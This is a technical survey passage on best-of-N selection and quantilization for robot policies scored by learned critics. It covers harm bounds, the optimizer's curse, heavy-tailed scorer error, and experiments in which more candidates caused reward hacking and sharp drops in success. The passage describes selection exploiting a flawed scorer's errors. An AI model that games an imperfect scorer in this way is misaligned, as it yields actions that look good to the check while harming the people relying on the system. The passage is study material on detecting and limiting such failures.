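Softmax and top-k selection also respond differently to an overrated action. Suppose 49 candidates have about the same score and the critic wrongly scores a 50th, harmful one above them. Choosing uniformly among the top 5 executes the harmful action 20% of the time, however far above the others it scores. Softmax selection with β = 1 executes it about 5% of the time if it scores one point above the others, but about 75% of the time if it scores five points above them.

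### From one decision to a whole episode

For rare harms, the bound has a simpler form. If each candidate is harmful with probability p, best-of-N can execute a harmful one only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, so the probability is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, this is close to N · p. Wahi notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

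An episode with T decisions involves N · T draws, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(N·T). Run backwards, it gives the safety the base policy must have before selection begins. The table shows this for a 60-step episode with a target of at most a 1% chance of harm, however badly the scorer ranks the candidates:

| System | Draws per episode | Harmful candidates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, one action at a time | 60 | 1 in 6,000 |
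| V-GPS, N = 50 | 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| VGAS, N = 8, 20 actions per decision | 24 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Hsieh and colleagues, N = 2, 8 actions per decision | 16 | 1 in 1,600 |

The requirement looks much looser for the chunked systems, but their candidates are longer, and a sequence of 20 actions has more chances to include a harmful one than a single action does. The V-GPS requirement would also be hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 300,000 candidates are harmful, engineers would need to draw about 900,000 candidates without finding a harmful one. They would also have to draw them from the states the robot reaches when the value model selects its actions, because harmful candidates can be more common there.

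### Quantilizing actions or whole trajectories

Limiting each action has a very different effect from limiting the whole trajectory. Suppose a robot makes two choices, how fast to move and how hard to grip, and the base policy samples each uniformly between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of the two, and a glass breaks only if both exceed 0.875.

| Rule | Average total score | Chance of breaking the glass |
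|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| Quantilize the pair, q = 1/8 | 1.67 | 12.5% |
| Quantilize each choice, q = 1/8 | 1.88 | 100% |

Quantilizing the pair keeps all combinations that sum to at least 1.5, and the dangerous corner makes up an eighth of those. Quantilizing each choice separately always lands in that corner, because the density ratio of 8 for each choice multiplies to 64 for the pair. Over T choices, the cap on this ratio becomes (1/q)^T. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilization that Taylor found.

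The problem disappears if the choices are independent and the total harm is a sum of terms that each depend on only one choice. Each term then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the sum. But a robot's early actions change the situations it faces later. Suppose the base policy carries a mug along the table edge 5% of the time, and its grip is careless enough to drop the mug 20% of the time there and 1% of the time on the safer route. It then drops the mug in about 2% of episodes. If a scorer favours both the edge route and the careless grip, best-of-10 takes the edge route 40% of the time and drops the mug in about 42% of episodes. That is 21 times the base rate, although neither decision made any action more than 10 times as likely as under the base policy.

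The cost bound for each step is relative to what the base policy would do in the robot's current state, but earlier selections may have led the robot to a state the base policy rarely visits. For small problems with known dynamics, a polynomial-time algorithm can limit how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy does. A robot with camera images and unknown physics can't use this algorithm directly.

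Another option is to select only once. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that wanders at random until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, then goes there and stays. Its average regret over time approaches zero as the share of states with false rewards shrinks. The method assumes that random wandering eventually reaches every state, but wandering at random would be a poor way for a robot to explore a kitchen.

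Carey tested a more practical version that quantilizes recorded trajectories. It ranks human demonstrations by a flawed whole-episode score, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a policy to imitate them. One of the three tasks used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The true objective rewarded distance and staying upright, but the score measured how far the robot leaned forward. A reinforcement learning agent that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than that agent. The one with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference.

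On the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers again beat the agent that maximised the score but did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball task. It also covers only the ideal quantilized distribution, not the errors introduced by training a network on a small set of selected demonstrations.

### Do the assumptions hold for a robot?

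The bound is a multiple of the base policy's harm, so it is useful only if the base policy is very safe. People demonstrating tasks rarely cause damage, but a policy trained on their demonstrations can fail in ways they didn't. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, ran π0.5 on simulated tasks with safety constraints, such as avoiding contact with a nearby hand. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, the policy violated a constraint in 10.3% of episodes without selection. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to whole episodes, the bound would be ten times that rate, which is more than 100% and therefore not a useful guarantee.

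The same is true of ordinary incompetence. Octo failed in 76% of the real-robot trials described earlier, so a limit of 50 times that failure rate is meaningless because it exceeds 100%. V-GPS reduced failures because its critic carried useful information, but the bound would be the same if the critic carried none. A quantilizer protects against harms that are rare under the base policy, but it isn't guaranteed to correct common mistakes.

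The assumption that c is never negative also matters. A base policy may have good habits that the score ignores, such as slowing down near people, and their benefits can offset harms in the average. Suppose 90% of its proposals bring an unscored benefit of 1 and 10% bring an unscored loss of 9. The average is zero, so the policy looks harmless. If the harmful 10% also have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from them and incurs a loss of 9 every time.

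Carey extended Taylor's bound to cover this case. If the unscored reward averages −k under the base and never exceeds c, its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1 this is −9, the loss in the example. If unscored rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee, and quantilization with q below 1 has none. If they have no upper limit but losses are bounded, quantilization has a guarantee, though either imitation or maximising the score has a better one.

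Additive harm is a reasonable approximation for wear on a joint, but not for situations the robot can't get out of. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe dead end as an action that passes a local safety check but leaves the base policy no chance of completing the task safely. For example, a robot might reach carefully into a gap from which every withdrawal it knows would knock something over. A measure of harm from single actions would assign the reach zero harm. Nguyen and colleagues derive an ideal score that includes the probability that the base policy would complete the task safely after the action. If harm were defined this way, a per-step cap would at least apply to the right quantity, though another controller may be able to escape a dead end for this policy.

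### Objections to quantilizers

One criticism is that the right q depends on how score relates to harm. A q that is too large keeps too many mediocre actions and gains little, while one that is too small may leave only actions that score well because they are harmful. If high scores are possible only through harmful actions, no value of q helps. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the harm, which the score leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q, which corresponds to N in best-of-N, as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

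The designer can set N from the rate of harmful actions they can tolerate, rather than from the score, because best-of-N selects a harmful action at most N times as often as the base policy proposes one. If a harmful action is tolerable in 1 of 1,000 decisions and the base policy proposes one in 1 of 100,000 draws, N can be as high as 100. This requires a good estimate of the base policy's rate, but that estimate doesn't depend on the scorer. The bound holds even if only harmful actions score well, and the remedy in that case is a better score.

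Another proposed rule picks at random among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. It avoids mediocre choices but gives up the guarantee. If only one action is within that range, the rule always picks it, no matter how unusual it is.

A more promising suggestion is to cap the score at a level that many safe actions can reach. Suppose a success classifier gives the same top score to every candidate likely to succeed, and 30% of the policy's proposals qualify. With ties broken at random, best-of-N makes each of them

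(1 − 0.7^N) / 0.3

times as likely. That is 3.2 for N = 10 and never more than 3.3. As N grows, best-of-N turns into an exact quantilizer with q = 0.3, and extra candidates stop adding risk. The V-GPS critic works against this because it prefers faster completion, so one success nearly always outranks another. Rounding the scores, or treating everything above a threshold as equal, would restore the ties. It wouldn't help if the harmful actions made up most of the tied group.

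*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely hand control to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. A policy that outputs only arm movements is unlikely to build another agent, but its engineers can cause a similar problem. If they train the policy to imitate the actions that best-of-10 selected, and then apply best-of-10 to the new policy, an action can become up to 100 times as likely as it was under the original policy, instead of 10.

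### What robot studies have measured

No published study appears to have measured harm on a robot under a true quantilizer, or under random choice among the top k of N candidates. Carey's Hopper experiment comes closest, but it was a simulation and measured distance and time upright, not damage.

Khattar and colleagues measured safety violations under best-of-N, also in simulation. Their scorer predicted each candidate's result with a physics simulator to which they had added errors. Across 60 task cases, raising N from 1 to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed scorers and to 4.5% with a perfect one. If violations were equally likely at every decision, the worst-case bound for N = 75 would allow them in nearly every episode. The average result was far better than the bound because even the flawed scores carried some information about safety,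 although violations increased on some tasks. The study also tested softmax selection, but it did not test a rule that ignores score differences within a top group.

Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked a frozen policy's candidate actions in six settings of a household-robot safety benchmark. This reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the base policy's. In one episode, the robot had to find an apple. It failed under the base policy with a cost of 23, gave up early under a rule that checked only local safety with a cost of 3, and reached the apple under their method with a cost of 11. The N-fold cap doesn't cover this method, because its candidates are the policy's most likely actions plus one sample, not independent draws. An action with a base probability of 1% could be a candidate at every step, and the robot could then execute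 it every time, 100 times as often as under the base policy.

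## Why can drawing more candidates lead to worse actions?

With an exact Q-function, extra candidates never make a policy worse, as Ghasemipour and colleagues proved. A learned scorer is not exact. Its score for a candidate is

score = true value + error

where the true value is the return that would really follow from the action. Taking the highest score favours candidates with a high true value, but it also favours candidates with a large positive error. Whether a larger N helps depends on which of these produces the top scores.

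A scorer's errors affect which action is chosen only when they differ between candidates. Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every true value, however large, leaves the ranking correct, so best-of-N does no harm.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten candidate grasps are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 points too high on average. This overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, so it grows more and more slowly as candidates are added. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in decision analysis, where an organisation that picks the project with the highest estimated value tends to be disappointed by it.

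The curse doesn't depend on bell-shaped errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. Let A be the option with the highest score and B the option that is truly best. Then

score(A) − value(A) ≥ score(A) − value(B) ≥ score(B) − value(B)

The first step holds because B's true value is at least A's, and the second holds because A's score is at least B's. The last expression averages zero, so A's overstatement averages at least zero.

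The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because their scores then differ only by error. Correlated errors reduce it. In Smith and Winkler's example, two equally good options are each overrated or underrated by the same amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overrated 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is overrated half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. A critic probably makes similar errors on two nearly identical grasps, so 50 similar candidates should produce less overstatement than 50 very different ones.

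A rule that switches away from a default only when an alternative scores higher has the same problem, even with a single alternative. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by e, where the measurement has unbiased Gaussian noise with standard deviation e. If the system accepts the change only when the measurement shows an improvement, the accepted measurements are too high by about 1.53e on average.

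The curse makes the winning candidate's score too optimistic, but choosing that candidate is still right if it also has the highest expected true value. The robot then does less well than the critic predicted.

### Independent Gaussian error slows the improvement

This is what happens when true values and errors are both Gaussian and independent of each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the true gain is then a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

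true gain = score gain × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

If the value model's errors vary as much as the true values do, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true value. The table gives the chosen action's average true value relative to the policy's average proposal, in standard deviations of true value.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
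|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

As N grows, the gap between the chosen action's score and its true value widens, but the true value never falls. More candidates help even when the critic is very noisy, though more slowly. If performance falls as N grows, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the true value.

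### Heavy-tailed error can erase the gain

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two numbers drawn from such a distribution is extremely large, it is usually because one of them alone is enormous. So if a critic's errors have a heavy tail and the true values do not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error.

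Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting for high scores can eventually achieve nothing. They assumed that the error in the score is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold t returns to the average for all options as t rises, even though the scores keep improving. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

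Quantilization chooses at random among proposals that score above a threshold. The results also apply to best-of-N, which chooses the highest-scoring of N independent draws. Given the runner-up's score, the winner has the same distribution as a random draw from all the policy's proposals that score higher than the runner-up. Best-of-N is therefore a quantilizer whose threshold is the runner-up's score, and that threshold rises as N grows.

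Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models, which score language-model answers. On 16,000 answers from a language model, the scores looked roughly Gaussian, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. A success classifier can't have heavy-tailed errors because its output lies between 0 and 1, but a Q-network's output usually has no such limit.

### Overrated rare actions make performance rise and then fall

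If the value model's errors are independent of how good an action is, selecting by its scores does no worse on average than the base policy. Selection does worse only if the model tends to overrate bad actions relative to good ones.

Suppose 2% of the policy's candidates are worthless, with a true value of 0, but the critic always gives them the highest scores. The other 98% have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic scores them correctly. If any of the N draws is worthless, the robot executes a worthless action. Otherwise it executes the best of N good ones, which has an average value of N/(N + 1). The expected true value is therefore

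0.98^N · N/(N + 1)

The first factor is the chance of drawing no worthless candidate, which shrinks toward zero as the number of candidates grows. The second factor rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1.

For comparison, the table includes a critic that scores the same candidates correctly and one whose errors are unrelated to quality. The second critic gives a random 2% of candidates hugely inflated scores, which vary so much that true value has no effect on which of these candidates ranks first. This roughly imitates a heavy tail, in a pool where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

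| N | No scoring faults | Inflated scores at random | Worthless actions always score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

When worthless actions score highest, the robot does best at N = 7. From N = 34 it does worse than with no selection, and at N = 100 it executes a worthless action 87% of the time. With random faults, performance also peaks, but it then falls toward 0.5 and does not drop below it.

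The best N has a simple formula. If a fraction p of candidates is worthless, going from N candidates to N + 1 multiplies the expected value by

(1 − p) · (N + 1)² / [N(N + 2)]

This is greater than 1 only while (N + 1)² < 1/p, so the best N is about 1/√p. Making the bad candidates 100 times rarer therefore raises the best N by a factor of only 10. The best N is about 7 for p = 2% and about 100 for p = 1 in 10,000.

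This critic would score about 96% on an ordinary accuracy test that asks it to rank two random candidates. It ranks them wrongly only when exactly one is worthless, which happens about 4% of the time. However, nearly all its mistakes involve the actions that best-of-N tends to select.

Milder errors can also make high scores a poor guide to value. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer whose errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, but are large for mediocre options and zero for the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre options with large positive errors, so strong selection can't find the outstanding ones.

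*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Depending on where the errors lie, this reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

### Why Q-functions overrate rare actions

The example assumed that the critic gives the worst candidates the highest scores. Real critics are rarely that bad, but their training can cause them to overrate unusual actions for several reasons.

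One reason is that the data contain few failures. The V-GPS critic was trained on many successful grasps, but on no episode that failed because the gripper closed one centimetre to the side of a pepper. A neural network tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, so the critic may score that miss highly too. Conservative training lowers the scores of unrecorded actions, but only those that come up during training.

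Bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own estimates as training targets, can spread these errors. If the critic overrates a next action that is not in the recordings, the error enters the target for the current action and then the targets for earlier steps.

When a backup takes a maximum over estimated values, the optimizer's curse inflates each target. Suppose the best-of-N backup in EMaQ compares ten equally good next actions whose scores have independent errors of standard deviation ε. The maximum is too high by 1.54ε on average. If nothing corrected this, 20 backups with γ = 0.98 would build up an overestimate of about 25ε. An equal overestimate for every candidate would not change which one is chosen, but the overestimate is likely to be larger for actions that lead to unfamiliar states. IQL avoids this source of error by using only recorded actions in its targets.

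Sparse rewards leave little direct evidence to correct such mistakes. With the V-GPS labels, the score of an action 50 steps before the end depends on a chain of about 50 estimates.

The real differences between good candidates are also small. With the V-GPS rewards, finishing one step later lowers an action's value by γ^k, where k is the number of steps left. At k = 50, the difference is 0.36 points on a scale of 50, so an error of 1% of the scale can reverse the ranking.

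Drawing more candidates makes these problems worse, as Wang and colleagues also warn. A clumsy action that the policy proposes once in 200 draws rarely appears among five candidates but appears among 100 about 40% of the time. Such an action may be rare because demonstrators avoided it, in which case the critic also has little data on it.

### How large can the gap between score and reality be?

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives a limit on the damage without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. The paper studies a planner that samples many action sequences and executes their score-weighted average, but the limit applies to any rule that changes the probabilities of the base policy's proposals, including best-of-N.

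Fix one state. Let w be an action's density ratio, e the scorer's error on it, and σ the standard deviation of e across the base policy's proposals, which is the error spread. The scored gain is how much selection raises the average score, and the true gain is how much it raises the average true value. Then

|scored gain − true gain| ≤ σ · √χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, or (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for best-of-N. The proof takes two lines:

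scored gain − true gain = E[(w − 1) · e] = E[(w − 1) · (e − ē)]

|E[(w − 1) · (e − ē)]| ≤ √E[(w − 1)²] · σ = √χ² · σ

E is the average over the base policy's proposals, and ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing because w averages 1. The second line follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and E[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence by definition.

The limit is zero when selection doesn't change the policy, and an error shared by every candidate doesn't affect it. No smaller limit holds in general, because this one is reached when the scorer overrates each action in proportion to w − 1, the extra weight that selection gives the action.

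Subtracting σ · √χ² from the scored gain leaves the true gain that a rule can guarantee. Suppose the scores are Gaussian and the error spread is half the spread of the scores. In standard deviations of score, best-of-N then gives:

| N | Scored gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the error is independent and Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | +0.28 | 0.42 |
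| 10 | 1.54 | 1.03 | +0.51 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.46 | −0.21 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.51 | −1.00 | 1.88 |

The guarantee is highest at N = 7 or 8 and turns negative just below N = 40. It falls because √χ² grows roughly as √(N/2), while the highest of N Gaussian scores grows only as √(2 log N).

These guarantees describe the worst case; independent Gaussian errors with the same spread would give a sizable gain at every N. The worst error is different for each N, so no single critic would produce the whole column. The worst-case critic for N = 50 underrates the bottom 92% of proposals by at most 0.1 standard deviations and overrates the best-scoring ones by up to 5 standard deviations. Its scores still have a correlation of about 0.87 with the true values, so a high correlation across all the proposals is not enough to make best-of-50 safe.

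The example with worthless actions comes close to this limit. If the critic scores those actions at 1, the error is 1 for 2% of candidates and 0 for the rest, so its spread is 0.14, again about half the spread of the scores. For N = 50, the scored gain exceeds the true gain by 0.62, close to the maximum possible excess of 0.69.

### When no amount of selection is safe

Bakshi and Bose also found that a scorer is too inaccurate to use if its error spread is at least as large as the spread of its scores. The true values might then all be equal, with every difference in score due to error, so no selection rule can guarantee a gain, and leaving the base policy alone gives the best guarantee.

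Equivalently, a positive gain can be guaranteed exactly when the scores correlate positively with the true returns across the policy's own proposals, whatever the scale of the scores. This guarantee holds only for a suitably weak selection rule and doesn't cover the size of the gain.

When the error spread is below the threshold, the rule with the best guarantee gives an action the weight

w = max(0, (score − c)/λ)

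where c is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1. Actions below the cut-off get no weight, and the weight of the others grows linearly with their score. The temperature λ sets the strength of the selection, and the best value is the one for which λ · √χ² equals the error spread.

For Gaussian scores and an error spread of half the score spread, this rule guarantees a gain of 0.53 standard deviations. Best-of-7 guarantees 0.52, so in this case argmax does almost as well when N is small. The danger at N = 50 comes from the number of candidates rather than from argmax itself.

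A corollary covers hard search, in which the planner puts all its weight on the best of N samples. The guaranteed gain is then

highest score − average score − σ · √(N − 1)

For Gaussian scores, this falls without limit as N grows. With N = 50 and typical Gaussian scores, the corollary gives about −1.25, while the table gives −0.21. The corollary gives a lower value because it measures the change from the N samples already drawn, which allows the error to fall on whichever sample won. The table measures the change from the policy that produced the samples, with an error fixed before the draw, so it is more relevant to a robot whose critic no longer changes.

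Bakshi and Bose analyse selection with exponential weights, which the softmax rule approaches when N is large. They show that stronger selection raises the true return as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated among the actions that selection currently favours. Once that correlation turns negative, stronger selection lowers the true return, even if the correlation across all proposals is still positive.

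### The measurement began with language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to fit curves to this rise and fall. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. They then ran best-of-N with the smaller models and graded the chosen answers with the large one. With d = √KL, the true gain followed

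gain = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the scorer. They chose this form using values of N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at N = 10, the gain would be gone at about N = 740. Not every case follows this curve. In the example with worthless actions, the peak is at N = 7 and the gain is gone by N = 34, whereas this curve would predict some gain until about N = 210.

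Bakshi and Bose's mathematics explains why such curves start straight for exponential weights. For small d, the true gain is √2 · ρ · d standard deviations of true value, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values across the proposals. This is ρ times Mroueh's ceiling from the earlier discussion of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. Larger scorers and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a larger language model did not, since the two sizes they tried peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If robots behave similarly, a better base policy would not by itself make a larger N safe.

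More training data for the scorer raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried values of N up to 8,192. The peak true gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, log M fit nearly as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows as log(p · M), where p reflects how much of the data is relevant to the prompt. By that reasoning, even a robot dataset with millions of comparisons supports only a modest N in a kitchen unlike any in the dataset.

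The decline also appears when an objective test determines whether answers are correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The score doesn't show when drawing more candidates starts to make results worse. In a similar test on GSM8K, *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score of the chosen answers kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) warns that it may be impossible in practice to know the number of candidates, N, at which the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. For a robot, the equivalent of a prompt is a single state, which is new at every decision.

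## What do robot experiments show as N grows?

Drawing more candidates has helped some robot policies, made little difference to others and severely hurt at least one. In the worst case, a policy that completed 75% of its simulated episodes completed about 4% when a critic chose among four candidates.

### The V-GPS critics in simulation

Nakamoto and colleagues varied N for Octo-small on two SIMPLER tasks, putting an eggplant in a basket and picking up a Coke can. They tested both of their critics, Cal-QL and IQL. Only Cal-QL penalises unfamiliar actions during training.

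| N | Eggplant, IQL | Eggplant, Cal-QL | Can, IQL | Can, Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small alone | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

On the eggplant task, the IQL critic did best at the smallest N tested. Its gain was gone by N = 30, and at N = 100 the robot did much worse than with no critic. With the Cal-QL critic, the success rate rose until N = 50, then fell 21 points at N = 100, though it was still higher than with Octo-small alone. If each setting had 300 trials, as in the main simulation tests, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points, so both declines are almost certainly real.

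Nakamoto and colleagues correctly conclude that Cal-QL is more robust to N, but its penalty only delayed the decline. Their real-robot trials used N = 50, the best setting in this sweep, so they don't show whether a larger N would have hurt performance.

On the can task, results changed little as N grew. Cal-QL gained 7 points with 10 candidates and nothing beyond that, while IQL varied between 0.30 and 0.37 with no trend. The policy and critics were the same as in the eggplant task, so the best N depends on the task as well as the critic, and tuning N on the can would not have revealed the problem with the eggplant.

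### Distance from a demonstration

Kwok and colleagues also varied N in their test on recorded states, which measures how far a scorer's choice is from the demonstrator's action. This error grew beyond 8 candidates with the V-GPS critic but kept falling up to 64 with RoboMonkey's own scorer.

RoboMonkey attributes the growing distance from the demonstration to exploitation of the V-GPS critic and describes its own scorer as robust to this problem. But RoboMonkey's scorer was trained on the same distance measure, whereas the V-GPS critic may pick an action far from the demonstration because that action is faster. A growing distance is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the robot would fail more often.

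RoboMonkey's steady improvement may also not carry over to other policies, since the same scorer did poorly when Kwok and colleagues later used it with π0.

### Sweeps in which more candidates helped

Success rates also rose with N in several experiments. In *DiVeR*, a small scorer trained on the policy's successes and failures raised π0's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks by 5.8 points with 32 candidates.

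*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) uses a scorer that predicts what each candidate would change in the scene. The system scored five candidates at each decision, but the experiment limited its choice to the first one, two, three or five. The success rates were 33.9%, 35.5%, 35.8% and 36.8%, respectively. Choosing among all five gave 52 more successes in 1,800 episodes than always taking the first.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on data pooled from many tasks, over repeated rounds of new robot episodes. With the policy's weights frozen, success on four tasks from the MolmoSpaces benchmark generally rose with N and was highest at N = 32.

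These results are encouraging, but none goes beyond 32 candidates. The Cal-QL critic also looked safe with 32 candidates on the eggplant task.

*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives more mixed results on a task of twisting a light bulb. It tested three versions of one policy, taken from successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Choosing among eight candidates cut the first version's average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9, but it increased the average for the second and third versions, which were better to begin with, by 2.3 and 2.2 attempts. Raising N from 8 to 32 did not improve the first version further.

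According to the report, the results differ because sampling helps an immature policy explore but pushes a nearly finished one away from its best action. However, the test also raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which changes the actions the policy proposes before any critic scores them. The higher temperature, rather than the selection, may have harmed the two better versions. Comparing against random choice among candidates drawn at the same temperature would separate the two effects.

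### Adding known errors to a scorer

Khattar and colleagues controlled the errors in their simulator-based scorer, so they could compare three flawed versions with a perfect one. The first flawed version had object positions wrong by about 10 cm in each direction. The second simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and the third simulated one that responded too strongly. The perfect version had no added error and used the same scoring rule, which looks five control steps ahead.

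Over all 60 cases, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes that the robot completed without a safety violation from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed scorers, and to 49.8% with the perfect one. The scorers' errors removed almost half of the possible gain.

Performance did fall at larger N in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near a simulated human hand, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task of handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. However, Khattar and colleagues selected these examples because they show the effect strongly, and the soda figures represent only five successes in ten episodes and one in ten. Across 60 cases and three kinds of error, chance would produce several drops of that size.

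Their count of individual decisions is better evidence. They saved all 75 candidates at each decision, then chose from only the first N. The rule took the candidate with the most predicted progress among those the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A small part of this rise may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, since the rule skips those. But the states were identical for every N, so differences between episodes can't explain the rise.

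In a frying-pan task, the score gave little indication of such problems. As N increased from 5 to 75, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with the flawed scorer but succeeded 100% of the time with the perfect one, so good candidates were available that the flawed scorer did not select.

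### A collapse with four candidates

The largest failure is in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, where Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N as a baseline for a different way of using a critic. They trained a separate critic for each task on recorded attempts by the base policy. Each critic was a group of ten networks, and its score was their average minus half their standard deviation, so disagreement lowered the score. They tried N = 4, 8 and 16 and reported the best value for each suite.

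With SmolVLA on LIBERO, selection raised average success by only half a percentage point, even with the best of three settings. Success rose from 76.6% to 78.0% on one suite and from 89.6% to 90.6% on another, stayed at 33.6% on the third, and fell from 71.6% to 71.2% on the fourth. With π0.5 on RoboCasa, the gain was 1.6 points.

They then tested MolmoAct2, a VLA with 5.5 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Pro, which repeats the LIBERO suites with changes to the scene. Each suite had 500 episodes. The figure in parentheses is the predicted advantage, or how far the chosen candidate's score exceeded the candidates' average.

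| Suite | MolmoAct2 alone | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% (0.22) | 2.0% (0.34) | 0.6% (0.45) |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% (0.22) | 0.0% (0.31) | 0.0% (0.36) |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% (0.25) | 1.2% (0.36) | 0.2% (0.44) |
| Long tasks | 65.8% | 0.2% (0.11) | 0.0% (0.14) | 0.0% (0.17) |

To rule out simple mistakes, Kim and colleagues confirmed that the software used the right critic, ranked high scores above low ones and drew the candidates independently. Using the same critic's gradient to adjust chunks during generation slightly improved MolmoAct2. They conclude that best-of-N over-optimized the critic, meaning that with more samples, selection increasingly favours unusual candidates whose values the critic overestimates.

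The growth in predicted advantage that they cite as the signature of over-optimization would occur even with a perfect critic, because the best of 16 scores is on average higher than the best of 4. For independent Gaussian scores, the advantage at N = 8 and N = 16 would be 1.38 and 1.72 times its value at N = 4. The measured ratios, averaged over the four suites, are 1.44 and 1.76. Since the advantage grew about as much as it would from drawing more samples alone, the evidence of over-optimization is the fall in success.

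### Can four draws do so much damage?

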